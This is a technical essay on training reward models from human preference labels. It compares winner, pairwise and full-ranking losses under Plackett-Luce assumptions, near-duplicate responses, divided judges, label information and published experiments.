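If judges' choices follow the Plackett-Luce model, a developer can train on winners, pairs or whole rankings and get the same scores. When independence of irrelevant alternatives fails, no set of scores fits every choice, and each kind of label leads to different scores. For pairs, Pukdee and colleagues prove that minimizing the loss finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the judges' actual preferences, as measured by KL divergence averaged over pairs, with more weight on the pairs that judges compare more often. Training on winners finds the closest fit to the probabilities of winners, and training on full rankings finds the closest fit to the probabilities of rankings. The examples below assume unlimited labels, so none of the differences come from a shortage of data.

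### Near-duplicates

Suppose a group contains responses A and B, plus A', a reworded copy of A. 60% of judges prefer the style of A and A', and 40% prefer B. The rewording doesn't matter to any judge, so they order A and A' at random. The rankings are therefore 30% A>A'>B, 30% A'>A>B, 20% B>A>A' and 20% B>A'>A. Without A', the learned score for A would exceed the score for B by $\log(0.6/0.4)\approx 0.41$ under every loss.

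With winner labels, A and A' split their supporters and each win 30% of the time, while B wins 40%. A's score minus B's is $\log(0.3/0.4)\approx-0.29$, so B scores higher even though its style is less popular.

When all pairs are compared, A and its copy A' each beat B 60% of the time, and each beats the other half the time. A single set of scores fits all three results, and it puts A 0.41 above B, the same gap as without the copy.

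For the full Plackett-Luce likelihood, let $w=e^{s_A-s_B}$, with A' scoring the same as A. Apart from a constant, the average log-likelihood of the rankings is

$$1.2\log w-\log(2w+1)-0.6\log(w+1).$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $\log w$ to zero gives

$$1.2-\frac{2w}{2w+1}-\frac{0.6\,w}{w+1}=0.$$

The solution is $w=2$, since $1.2-0.8-0.4=0$, so A leads by $\log 2=0.69$. This exaggerates A's lead because whenever A or A' comes first, the other comes second, ahead of B. The likelihood treats this second place as a separate choice against B, although it reflects the same taste as the judge's first choice.

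The pairwise formula alone doesn't prevent vote splitting. A developer who has only winner labels can make pairs by matching each winner with each loser in its group. A then beats B in 30% of groups and loses to B in 40%, which again gives a difference of -0.29. Using all pairs gives the correct result only if the order of the losers is known.

Even comparing all pairs can give a misleading ranking when a copy of a response changes the mix of opponents. Suppose that among three different responses, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 55% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. If judges compare all pairs equally often, the scores rank the responses by average win rate, which is 0.575 for A and 0.55 for B. If an exact copy of C is added, A's average falls to 0.567 and B's rises to 0.6. B overtakes A, even though the judges' preferences are the same, because C now counts twice as an opponent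 and B beats C more often than A does.

#### Removing or down-weighting copies

In the theory of voting, a rule is independent of clones if adding a copy of a candidate doesn't change the outcome. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt this condition to reward models by requiring that the learned scores barely change when a response very similar to an existing one is added. They prove that the standard method, the pairwise loss with a penalty on large scores, doesn't meet this requirement.

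The simplest remedy is to remove copies before anyone labels the group. In the first example this leaves A and B, and every loss gives 0.41. If the labels already exist, the developer can merge A and A' into one response and credit it with the wins of both, which restores the 60-40 split. Deleting A' along with the groups it won would be a mistake, because A would still have 30 wins to B's 40.

Another option for winner labels is to give each copy half the weight in the softmax by adding $\log\frac12$ to its score during training. The learned score difference is then $\log(0.3/0.4)-\log\frac12=0.41$. This result is exact only because A and A' split their supporters equally.

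For pairwise comparisons, Procaccia and colleagues propose a weighted loss that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours and more to unusual ones. The scores then reflect weighted average win rates. In the example with two copies of C, giving each copy half the weight restores the original averages of 0.575 and 0.55. They prove that the weighted method is robust to approximate clones. In their test on answers to a single prompt, with language models as both writers and judges, adding near-copies changed the standard model's scores significantly more than the weighted model's.

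All of these remedies need a way to decide which responses are copies. Procaccia and colleagues suggest using the distance between embeddings, and their theory assumes that each judge's reward changes only gradually with this distance. This assumption may be reasonable for style, but it is a poor one for correctness. Two proofs that differ in one sign, or two sets of instructions that differ in the word "not", can have almost the same embedding even when one of them is wrong. Removing one as a copy would delete the comparison most needed to train the reward model. A strict distance threshold avoids this but leaves looser paraphrases in the group, where they can still split the vote.

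### Divided judges

Judges can also disagree about responses that are all different. Suppose 40% of them rank A>C>B, 35% rank B>C>A, 12.5% rank C>A>B and 12.5% rank C>B>A. The judges who rank A first all rank B last, and vice versa. C is the first choice of only a quarter of judges, but nobody ranks it last.

C beats A in 60% of comparisons and B in 65%, and A beats B in 52.5%. Each method then gives the following scores, with A's score set to zero:

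| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first places | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Average win rate over all pairs | 46.25% | 41.25% | 62.5% |
| Score from winner labels | 0 | -0.13 | -0.47 |
| Score from all pairs | 0 | -0.14 | 0.44 |
| Score from full rankings | 0 | -0.15 | 0.62 |

Scores learned from winner labels rank the responses A, B, C, while scores learned from pairs rank them C, A, B. In this example, full rankings give the same order as pairs, with a larger lead for C.

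The two orders correspond to two voting rules, plurality and the Borda count. Under plurality, each voter names one candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Winner labels for a fixed group record these votes. Under the Borda count, a candidate earns a point for every candidate that a voter ranks below it. Its average points per voter, divided by the number of opponents, is its average pairwise win rate.

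When groups are random samples from a larger pool, their size determines which voting rule the training resembles. With a pool of ten responses and a judge who makes no errors, the judge's second choice wins 89% of its pairs and 67% of its groups of four, while the fifth choice wins 56% and 12%. In a group of all ten, only the first choice wins. Because the scores follow win rates, larger groups move the result from the Borda count towards plurality, which lowers the relative score of a compromise response like C.

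The learned scores also depend on the choice of pairs. If a developer keeps only the best and worst responses from each ranking, C wins every comparison it appears in, and its score rises without limit.

Selecting pairs by position distorts the scores even when the rankings follow the Plackett-Luce model. Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso (2017), in *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data*, give an example with three items whose values of $e^u$ are 14, 5 and 1. If the data contain only the top two items of each ranking, the odds fall from 2.8 to 2.5 for the first item over the second, from 5 to 1.27 for the second over the third, and from 14 to 3.17 for the first over the third. These frequencies still fit a Plackett-Luce model, contrary to what the paper says, because the first two odds multiply to give the third, as the Bradley-Terry model requires. The order is still right,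 but the score difference between the first and third items is 1.15 instead of 2.64, and a test of how well the model fits would not reveal the problem.

#### Neither order has to match average utility

Suppose each judge's utilities are 2 for their first choice, 1 for their second and 0 for their third. Average utility is then 0.925 for A, 0.825 for B and 1.25 for C, which gives the Borda order. Now suppose the 35% who rank B first have a utility of 4 for it instead of 2. B's average rises to 1.525 and becomes the highest. No judge's ranking changes, so the labels stay the same, and training on them cannot reveal the change in utilities, whatever loss is used.

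Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study this problem in general. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects the labels but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the judge is or which instructions they followed. They prove that the pairwise loss orders responses by their Borda count if all pairs are equally common, and that no method using only comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities.

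One example is a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Suppose including this information lowers utility by 1 unit for 80% of users and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Average utility rises by 1.2, but 80% of the comparisons favour the response without the information, so the response that includes it gets a learned score 1.39 lower.

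A comparison records which response a judge prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda count averages each response's percentile in each judge's own ranking. A response that would transform someone's life therefore counts for little more than one they slightly prefer to the rest. Whether that is a flaw depends on the case, and they note that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

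The Borda order matches the order of average utilities when the responses' deviations from their average utilities are independent and follow the same distribution, under mild conditions on that distribution. Ordinary judging errors may come close to meeting these requirements, but opposing tastes violate independence because a judge who likes A more than the average judge does tends to like B less.

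Even when each judge's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the pooled choices don't determine the average difference in utility between two responses. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time, averaged over two equally common judges. Both judges could prefer A by 0.41. Or one could prefer A by 9.21 and the other prefer B by 1.39, which gives the same 60% but an average difference of 3.91. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, for any training method, some pair of judges makes the error in this difference arbitrarily large. With two equally common judges and two responses, the more popular response always has the higher average utility. When the groups of judges differ in size, as in the Pell Grant example, the more popular response can have the lower average utility.

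#### Majority winners and false reports

A natural requirement for a voting rule is that it rank first any candidate whom a majority prefers to each of the others. Winner labels do not meet this requirement in the divided group, where C beats both A and B but gets the lowest score.

The pairwise loss over all pairs can also fail to rank responses by average utility. Suppose 60% of judges rank A>B>C and 40% rank B>C>A. A beats each of the others 60-40, but B always beats C, so B's average win rate is 0.7 and A's is 0.6. The loss therefore puts B first. If the majority prefers A strongly enough, A has the highest average utility, so the loss can produce a different ranking from average utility even when a majority of judges agrees with the average-utility ranking on every pair.

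The same example shows how judges can gain by misreporting their preferences. If A's supporters claim to prefer C to B, B's average win rate falls to 0.4, C's rises to 0.5, and A comes first. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out this weakness of the Borda count. It matters most when the judges are users with a stake in the result.

### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose to have the reward model predict a distribution of utilities for each response, to represent how different judges would see it. In one version, the distribution is normal with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the loss for a comparison that $a$ wins against $b$ is

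$$-\log\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The other version predicts probabilities for a fixed set of utility values. The spread is meant to measure disagreement between judges, so it doesn't vanish as the data grow.

They tested both on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which labelers judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The reward model's input doesn't include which standard applied. For the test, they used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful output, each with one safe and one harmful response, and counted how often the reward model scored the harmful one higher. A cautious developer can score each response by the 1st percentile of its distribution, so that a response scores high only if it would satisfy nearly every judge.

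| Reward model trained on both halves | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Normal, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Normal, 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed values, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The benefit comes from the cautious scoring, since both new models do worse than the standard one when they use the mean instead. Cautious scoring lowers accuracy on helpfulness by about two points. A standard model trained only on the harmlessness half preferred the harmful response 3.7% of the time, but its accuracy on helpfulness was 49.5%, no better than guessing. The experiment tested reward models only on existing responses, so it doesn't show how a language model trained on the cautious scores would behave.

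The predicted distributions also help detect data that mixes different standards of judgment. In the version that predicts normal distributions, differences between responses explained 89% of the variation in utility when the model was trained on the helpfulness data, 77% when it was trained on the harmlessness data, and only 53% when it was trained on both.

Another approach is to train a separate reward model for each group of judges. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) does this with expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating which group each judge belongs to and refitting each group's model. The language model is then trained to maximise the reward of the worst-off group. In the divided example with utilities of 2, 1 and 0, this rule picks C, the only response that gives every judge at least 1.

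Chakraborty and colleagues also derive a lower bound on how far a single reward model's parameters must be from those that suit a particular group. The bound grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and as its share of the judges shrinks. In one of their experiments, a majority wanted movie reviews with positive sentiment and a minority wanted concise ones. A language model trained on a single reward produced very positive text but did not satisfy the minority's preference for concision.

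Separate models take more compute to train and run, and the developer has to choose the number of groups. One comparison is very weak evidence of which group a judge belongs to, so the method works best with several labels from each judge and a record of who gave them. Finding the worst-off group is also a problem, because each group's scores have their own prompt offset and are in units of that group's noise. Choices alone therefore don't show whether a score of 1 in one group is better or worse than a score of 2 in another, and the developer has to normalise the scores in a way that the data cannot justify.

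### Responses that are sometimes excellent

Judges may agree closely about one response and disagree widely about another. Suppose the perceived quality of ordinary responses is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A steady response always has a perceived quality of 0.5. An uneven response has a lower mean, 0.3, but a standard deviation of 2. All draws are independent.

Against one ordinary opponent, the steady response wins with probability $\Phi(0.5)=0.69$ and the uneven one with probability $\Phi(0.3/\sqrt5)=0.55$. Against $n$ opponents, the probabilities are $\Phi(0.5)^n$ for the steady response and the average of $\Phi(0.3+2Z)^n$ over a standard normal $Z$ for the uneven one:

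| Number of opponents | Steady response wins | Uneven response wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.31 |

The ranking of the steady and uneven responses reverses between groups of three and groups of four. In a group of eight, the best of the seven ordinary responses has an average perceived quality of about 1.35. The uneven response exceeds this level 30% of the time. The steady one never does, so it wins only when all seven opponents happen to do badly.

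Group size has a large effect on the scores. If ordinary responses score 0, the steady response scores 0.81 and the uneven one 0.21 in pairs, but they score -0.56 and 1.14 in groups of eight. The steady response is better than the average opponent, but it wins a group of eight less than one time in eight, so it scores below every ordinary response. Rank consistency fails whichever response we call better, because replacing the steady response with the uneven one raises the chance of winning in a large group and lowers it in a small one.

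Whether this is desirable depends on how the responses will be used. If users see eight drafts and keep one, winner labels from groups of eight are suitable, because a response that some people love is more useful than one that everybody finds decent. If every user gets a single response, average quality matters more, and pairwise comparisons are the better choice. Splitting full rankings of eight into all their pairs would also keep the steady response ahead, since its win rate against each ordinary opponent is still 0.69.

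Large groups are most harmful when the variation comes from judging errors. Labelers may find a long technical argument hard to assess and sometimes greatly overrate it. In a large group, the winner is often one the labeler has overrated, so the reward model learns to favour responses that are hard to judge. Reinforcement learning would then train the policy to produce more of them.

Winner labels also don't record how badly a response loses. Uneven medical advice, excellent for some patients and dangerous for others, can often win when the group of responses is large. The distributional model of Siththaranjan and colleagues fits this case well because its version with normally distributed scores gives exactly the pairwise probabilities in the example. The 1st percentile is -4.35 for the uneven response and 0.5 for the steady one, so scoring cautiously by this percentile would strongly favor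 the steady one.

### The shape of the noise

In a milder departure from the softmax model, the errors are still independent and identically distributed across candidates, but their distribution is not Gumbel. Rank consistency still holds, so the scores keep the correct order, but the gaps between them depend on the group size. Suppose the errors are standard normal, A has utility 1, and all its opponents have utility 0. In pairs, A wins with probability 0.76, so its score is 1.15 higher than its opponent's. In groups of eight, A wins with probability 0.385 and each opponent with probability 0.088, so the difference grows to 1.48. With Gumbel errors, the difference would be 1 for every group size.

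In *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models*, Alovisetti, Mussi and Metelli (2026) study how many labels it takes to recover the order of the items. They assume that the noise has the same log-concave distribution for every item, meaning that the logarithm of its density is a concave function, as it is for the normal, logistic and Gumbel distributions. A judge repeatedly assesses the same fixed set of items. Ranking the items by their win counts eventually gives the right order, and the method needs only an upper limit on the noise variance.

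They count a ranking as accurate if it never reverses two items whose utilities differ by $\varepsilon$ or more. With full rankings, the number of labels needed in the worst case grows as $V/\varepsilon^2$, where $V$ is the limit on the variance. With winner labels it grows as

$$\frac{V}{P_{\min}\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $P_{\min}$ is the winning probability of the item that wins least often. Alovisetti and colleagues prove that no method can do better than these rates, apart from logarithmic factors. For eight items with Gumbel noise and utilities one unit apart, the worst item wins about once in 1,700 groups. The rate for winner labels is then about 1,700 times the rate for full rankings.

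This drawback matters only if the developer needs the order of the weak responses. Alovisetti and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work under the Plackett-Luce model that measured errors by differences in $e^u$. That difference is almost zero for two poor items, so a method can leave them in the wrong order and need far fewer labels. The looser measure may be good enough for best-of-N sampling. The analysis has no experiments with reward models, which are rarely trained on the same group twice. Its assumptions also exclude near-duplicates and responses with unequal variance, so it doesn't guarantee the correct order in those examples.

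#### Scores with a ceiling

Erol and colleagues use extreme value theory, which describes the largest of many random draws, to study the shape of the noise. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of the largest approaches one of three shapes, depending on whether large values are very common, quickly become rare or cannot exceed a fixed limit. The softmax corresponds to the second case. Because cosine similarities cannot exceed 1, Erol and colleagues suspected that the third, the Weibull, would better describe the hardest negatives. They fitted a distribution to the highest similarities from a trained image model and found a shape parameter of -0.39, where a negative value indicates a fixed upper limit.

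One alternative replaces the similarity $s$ in the softmax with $-\log(1-s)$, which stretches differences between similarities near 1. Going from 0 to 0.5 adds 0.69 on the new scale, and going from 0.5 to 0.9 adds another 1.61. Changing the temperature cannot do this because it stretches all differences equally. For image models trained on three datasets, the best-fitting mixture of the two scales put a weight between 0.33 and 0.50 on the new one, and it raised the typical probability of the correct match on held-out data by 25% to 43%.

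Their training method, WEINCE, builds on this by adjusting the mixture for each example according to how close its hardest negatives are to the ceiling. It added less than 1% to the training time in one test. The accuracy of a simple classifier trained on the resulting image features rose from 51.2% to 56.0% on CIFAR-100 with the larger of two networks, but only from 81.6% to 81.9% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller one. On Tiny-ImageNet, accuracy with one network fell from 30.8% to 30.7%. For sentence embeddings, the correlation with human similarity ratings rose from 71.7 to 76.4 on a scale of 100.

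These experiments all concern representation learning, where the positive is another view of the same image or sentence, not a judge's choice. As in any constructed group, the softmax doesn't depend on the noise. The results are therefore better evidence that raw cosine similarity is a poor scale for the score than that judges' errors follow a Weibull distribution.

The last layer of most reward models can also output any number, so these models can learn the stretched scale without the correction. The correction could still help a reward model that scores responses by cosine similarity or limits its output to a fixed range. It would not help with duplicates or divided judges, because a softmax over transformed scores still makes the odds between two candidates independent of the rest of the group.

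## Choosing between pairwise and listwise training

With two candidates per group, the pairwise and listwise losses are the same formula. With larger groups, they still recover the same scores if choices follow the Plackett-Luce model. They recover different scores when judges are divided or groups contain near-duplicates, so a developer who expects either problem has to decide which scores to aim for. Otherwise, the choice depends on how precisely each loss estimates the scores from a limited number of labels and how it behaves in training.

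Developers can choose what to ask labelers for separately from which loss to train with. For example, they can train on a ranking of four responses with ListMLE, or split it into six pairs and use the pairwise loss. Many comparisons of pairwise and listwise training change both the labels and the loss, which makes their results hard to interpret.

### How much information a label carries

Fisher information measures how precisely a label determines the scores. It is the curvature of the expected loss at the true scores. If the expected loss rises steeply as the scores move away from the truth, a few labels are enough to locate them. For a single choice from a group with choice probabilities $p$, the information matrix is $\text{diag}(p)-pp^\top$. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, is

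$$\sum_{i\in S}p_i(1-p_i)=1-\sum_{i\in S}p_i^2.$$

For $K$ equally good candidates, every $p_i$ is $1/K$ and the trace of the information matrix is $1-1/K$. The trace is therefore 0.5 for choosing the better of two candidates and 0.75 for choosing the best of four. A full ranking is a series of choices from shrinking groups, so its information is the sum of the information from each choice. For four candidates, the trace is $0.75+0.667+0.5\approx1.92$.

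Suppose labelers judge the same four equally good responses 1,000 times. The standard error of the difference between two scores is about 0.11 if they compare a random pair each time, 0.09 if they pick the best of the four, and 0.06 if they rank all four.

Larger groups add little information to a winner label, because the trace of its Fisher information matrix stays below 1, the total for two evenly matched pairs. A full ranking keeps gaining information as the group grows. With nine equally good responses, the trace is 0.89 for the winner label and 6.17 for the ranking. Rankings also help when the winner is obvious. If one response is far better than three others of equal quality, naming the winner provides almost no information, but the full ranking still has a trace of 1.17 from the order of the other three.

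These figures are per label, but some labels take longer to produce than others. The winner of four carries 1.5 times as much information as a pair, but the labeler reads twice as many responses. Suppose that labelers spend all their time reading, and that the prompt takes as long to read as $r$ responses. A pair then takes as long as reading $2+r$ responses and a group of four as long as reading $4+r$, so the group of four gives more information per unit of time only if $r$ is above 2. Groups of four are therefore more efficient when the prompt is long and the responses are short, and pairs are more efficient for one-line questions with long answers.

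A full ranking of four responses is worth 3.8 pairwise comparisons, so ranking is a better use of labeling time if it takes less than 3.8 times as long as one comparison. Sorting four responses by comparing two at a time takes 4.7 comparisons on average, but these should be faster than comparisons of new pairs because the labeler reads only four responses in total and has already seen both responses in most of the comparisons.

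### Six pairs from one ranking

The six pairs from a ranking of four candidates contain less information than six pairs that labelers judge independently. If the ranking puts A above B and B above C, the comparison of A with C adds nothing. Six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, and only 24 form a ranking.

The loss of information can be calculated for four equally good candidates. If labelers judge the pairs independently, a candidate's number of wins against its three opponents is distributed like the number of heads in three coin flips, so its variance is 0.75. In a ranking, the candidate is equally likely to win 0, 1, 2 or 3 comparisons, so the variance is 1.25. The variance of the gradient is therefore 1.67 times as large, and the information in the six pairs falls from 3 to 1.8.

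| Label | 2 candidates | 4 candidates | 9 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner only | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Full ranking, exact likelihood | 0.50 | 1.92 | 6.17 |
| Full ranking, split into all pairs | 0.50 | 1.80 | 5.40 |
| All pairs, judged independently | 0.50 | 3.00 | 18.00 |

Splitting a ranking into all its pairs keeps 94% of the information with four candidates and 87.5% with nine. The share falls towards 75% as the number of candidates grows. Splitting a winner label into one pair for each loser loses no information when the candidates are equally good. Counting the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine as independent labels would be a much larger error, since together they carry about as much information as 11 independent labels.

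Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, compare the two ways of training on rankings. They assume that choices follow the Plackett-Luce model and that the reward is a linear function of fixed features, which amounts to training only the last layer of a reward model. Both methods converge to the true parameters, but the exact likelihood has lower variance when there are many rankings. (Their information matrix, as printed, counts each pair of candidates twice, so it gives double the values in the table.) In their simulations, which used up to 500 rankings and random three-dimensional features, the exact likelihood had a smaller error with four candidates, and its advantage was larger with nine.

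Zhu and colleagues' guarantees for finite datasets seem to favour pairs, because the error bound for the exact likelihood grows with $K^2$ and the bound for pairs doesn't. They attribute this to a loose analysis. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, Lee, Yi and Oh later showed that longer rankings can reduce the number of labels needed, provided the developer selects informative candidates. But in their experiments, splitting the same rankings into pairs took less computation and worked better than using the exact likelihood, so its small theoretical advantage can disappear in practice.

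Neither loss makes up for poor coverage of the possible responses. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible actions in which picking the action with the highest estimated reward falls at least 0.1 short of the best expected reward, however large the dataset. This happens because the estimate for an action that rarely appears in the data can be far too high. Subtracting a measure of uncertainty from the scores corrects this, and the shortfall then shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of samples.

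#### Which pairs to keep

The Plackett-Luce model builds a ranking by choosing one candidate at a time from those that remain. A developer doesn't have to train on every pair in the ranking, but the selection of pairs has to follow these steps. Comparing the candidate chosen at each step with every remaining one gives the right odds for every pair, because the odds of one candidate over another don't depend on what else remains. The developer can do this for all the steps or only the first few.

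Picking pairs by the position of both candidates breaks this rule. Keeping only the top two items of each ranking, as in Ahmadi Fahandar and colleagues' example, makes the score differences too small. Keeping only the best and worst responses, another common shortcut, makes them too large. With the same three items, whose values of $e^u$ are 14, 5 and 1, the first item is ranked best and the second worst seven times as often as the other way round, so the learned score difference between them is 1.95 instead of 1.03.

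If labelers can reliably rank only the best few responses, comparing each of those with everything below it is a valid compromise. *PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (2018) studies how many group choices an algorithm needs to find a nearly best item, and shows that ranking the top $m$ items instead of naming one winner can make learning $m$ times as efficient. The Fisher information grows by a similar factor. For nine equally good candidates, its trace is 2.62 when the top three are ranked, which is 2.9 times the trace when only the winner is named.

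#### Building lists from pairs

Conversely, a developer can put pairwise comparisons into a listwise loss. *ResponseRank* (2025) ranks whole comparisons by the strength of the preference, which a labeler's response time can help indicate. The model assigns each comparison a signed strength $d$, and an anchor with strength zero goes at the bottom of the list. The Plackett-Luce loss on this list is lower when the model places strong preferences above weak ones and gives every comparison a positive strength in the direction the labeler chose.

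If $d$ is the difference between two responses' scores, the prompt offset cancels within each comparison, so one list can contain comparisons from different prompts. If the list contains only one comparison and the anchor, the predicted probability is $e^d/(e^d+1)=\sigma(d)$, and the method reduces to the ordinary pairwise loss. The method depends on the evidence about preference strength, which can be ambiguous. For example, a labeler may be slow because the responses are close in quality or because they are long.

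### High-scoring losers

The two losses also correct mistakes differently. Suppose the labeler's choice has a score of 0 and the three losers have scores of 4, 2 and -2, so the model is badly wrong about two of them. The table shows how strongly each loss pushes the losers' scores down:

| Loser's score | Softmax | Pairwise, averaged over losers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.865 | 0.327 |
| 2 | 0.117 | 0.294 |
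| -2 | 0.002 | 0.040 |

In the listwise loss, the softmax puts 88% of the total downward push on the highest-scoring loser. In the pairwise loss, the push on each loser levels off near its maximum once the loser scores well above the winner, so the losers with scores of 4 and 2 are pushed down by similar amounts.

When the model overrates a bad response, the softmax's focus on high-scoring losers corrects the error quickly. But if the response is as good as the winner and the labeler overlooked it, most of the gradient goes into learning the labeler's mistake. This is a reason to prefer pairwise training when groups contain many acceptable responses and labelers are hurried.

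The choice between pairwise and listwise losses matters mainly early in training and in groups that the model gets wrong. Once the winner's score $s_b$ is well above the others, both losses give a loser with score $s_j$ a gradient roughly proportional to $e^{s_j-s_b}$. The gradients then differ only by a constant factor, which the learning rate can offset.

### Correlated pairs and overfitting

Correlated pairs can also cause overfitting, as OpenAI found when training InstructGPT's reward model. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and each ranking was split into all its pairs. Shuffling the pairs into one dataset caused the reward model to overfit in a single pass. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so one pass trains the model on it eight separate times.

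They treated all the pairs from a prompt as one training example, so the model scored each response once and made one update from all the pairs. This stopped the overfitting and improved accuracy on held-out comparisons. It also saved computation, because a ranking of nine responses took nine passes through the model instead of 72.

The InstructGPT loss stayed pairwise, so the improvement came from batching. A comparison of listwise and pairwise losses should therefore keep each prompt's responses together in a batch for both. Otherwise the listwise loss may do better only because it uses each response once per pass through the data. Responses to the same prompt should also all be in either the training set or the test set.

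When groups are kept together, both losses need $K$ passes through the model, and the loss itself adds negligible compute. Training on pairs can still take less memory. The softmax gradient depends on all $K$ scores, so the standard implementation holds the whole group in memory. A group of nine long responses may not fit, in which case a developer can use smaller groups or pairs.

The difficulty of comparing many items at once also limits how many a labeler should rank. Zhu and colleagues restrict their analysis to small groups for this reason, citing a recommendation of at most seven items. A ranking of nine is highly informative only if the labeler really compared the lower-ranked items. If the order of the last five is close to random, it will count as evidence that those five are equally good under both the exact likelihood and the all-pairs loss.

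### Near-certain preferences

Preferences close to 0% or 100% make the fitted probabilities unstable. If A and C each beat B 99% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model gives A and C the same score and predicts that each beats the other half the time. If A's win rate against B then rises to 99.9% while C's stays at 99%, the difference between A's score and B's rises from 4.60 to 6.91, and the predicted chance that A beats C rises from 50% to 91%. In 1,000 comparisons with B, A loses ten times at the lower win rate and once at the higher one, so a few labeling errors can have this effect.

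*Beyond Pairwise Feedback* reports that Xu and Kankanhalli found this fragility in both the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, but proved that Plackett-Luce, the listwise model, is strictly more robust. This favours rankings when preferences are very strong, but the argument is limited because a reward model turns its scores into pairwise probabilities with the same logistic function whichever loss trained it. Penalising large scores, or including more comparisons between A and C, addresses the problem directly.

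### Ranked lists of robot behaviour

The theory predicts small differences between pairwise and listwise training when both use the same labels. Experiments have found both small and large differences, but many of them have explanations other than the choice of loss.

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, trained reward models for a simulated robot arm. Their method, LiRE, builds ranked lists from ordinary comparisons between two short stretches of behaviour. It places each new stretch in the list by binary search, comparing it first with one near the middle, then with one in the middle of the upper or lower half, and so on. In the main experiments, a program that knew the true reward answered the comparisons, so the labels had no errors.

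They then trained reward models on the lists, trained a policy on each learned reward, and measured how often the robot succeeded at eight tasks. They used six random seeds per task. The averages over the eight tasks, with 500 comparisons, are:

| Labels | Loss | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs | Logistic pairwise, 300 epochs | 40.4% |
| Separate pairs | Logistic pairwise, 5,000 epochs | 56.7% |
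| Ranked lists | Logistic pairwise, 300 epochs | 45.9% |
| Ranked lists | Logistic pairwise, 5,000 epochs | 74.6% |
| Ranked lists | Ratio pairwise, 300 epochs | 74.8% |
| Ranked lists | ListNet | 67.0% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data. The ratio version replaces the logistic function with $r_1/(r_1+r_2)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the positive rewards of the two stretches.

Choi and colleagues compare the last two rows and conclude that pairwise training is more stable and usually better. The pairwise ratio loss did better than ListNet on five of the eight tasks with 500 comparisons and on six with 1,000. But nearly all of its lead in the 500-comparison average comes from one task, pressing a button behind a wall, where it succeeded 79.1% of the time, compared with 17.7% for ListNet. Without that task, the averages are 74.2% for the ratio loss and 74.0% for ListNet. The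 claim of greater stability is also doubtful, because with 500 comparisons the pairwise results varied more between runs on six of the eight tasks.

The form of the pairwise loss mattered more than the choice between pairs and lists. With the logistic function and 300 epochs, pairwise training did worse than ListNet on six tasks, and its average was 21 points lower. After 5,000 epochs, its average was higher than the ListNet average in the table, so changing the training schedule can reverse the result.

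The losses also used different label information. The pairwise losses used only the order of each list, but ListNet needs grades, so Choi and colleagues assigned evenly spaced ones. If the true rewards are unevenly spaced, training on these grades gives ListNet the wrong distances between them.

The ratio loss is the Bradley-Terry model with $r=e^u$, so the learned reward is the exponential of the utility. This magnifies differences between the best stretches, which apparently helped the policies. But the reward is only a monotone transform of the utility, so differences in reward don't match differences in utility.

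The experiment gives stronger evidence for collecting rankings than for any particular loss. With the logistic pairwise loss and 5,000 epochs, ranked lists beat separate pairs by 18 points for the same number of comparisons. Because the order is transitive, each comparison in a list implied about 11 pairs on average. In a test on one task, where one of the researchers answered 200 comparisons per method, success rose from 38.0% with separate pairs to 78.3% with lists, also with the logistic loss. This small test suggests that the benefit doesn't require perfect labels.

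### Graded explanations

Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) report a clear win for ListNet in *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*. Their reward models scored explanations of why one sentence supports, contradicts or is neutral toward another. Each group had five explanations, from good to nonsensical. A person wrote the best one, and templates produced the other four. A program then gave each explanation a grade between 0 and 1, drawn from the range for its quality level and adjusted slightly for features such as keywords.

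With DeBERTa-v3, a language model of 184 million parameters, the validation results were:

| Loss | NDCG, top five | Rank correlation | Spread relative to grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.789 | 0.512 | 0.089 |
| RankNet (pairwise) | 0.856 | 0.682 | 0.341 |
| ListNet | 0.912 | 0.798 | 0.847 |

The rank correlation is Spearman's, which is 1 for a perfect order. The last column is the standard deviation of the scores divided by that of the grades. On 200 held-out groups, ListNet put 87% of pairs in the same order as their grades, and RankNet 76%. The results include no measure of variation between runs, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to the random seed.

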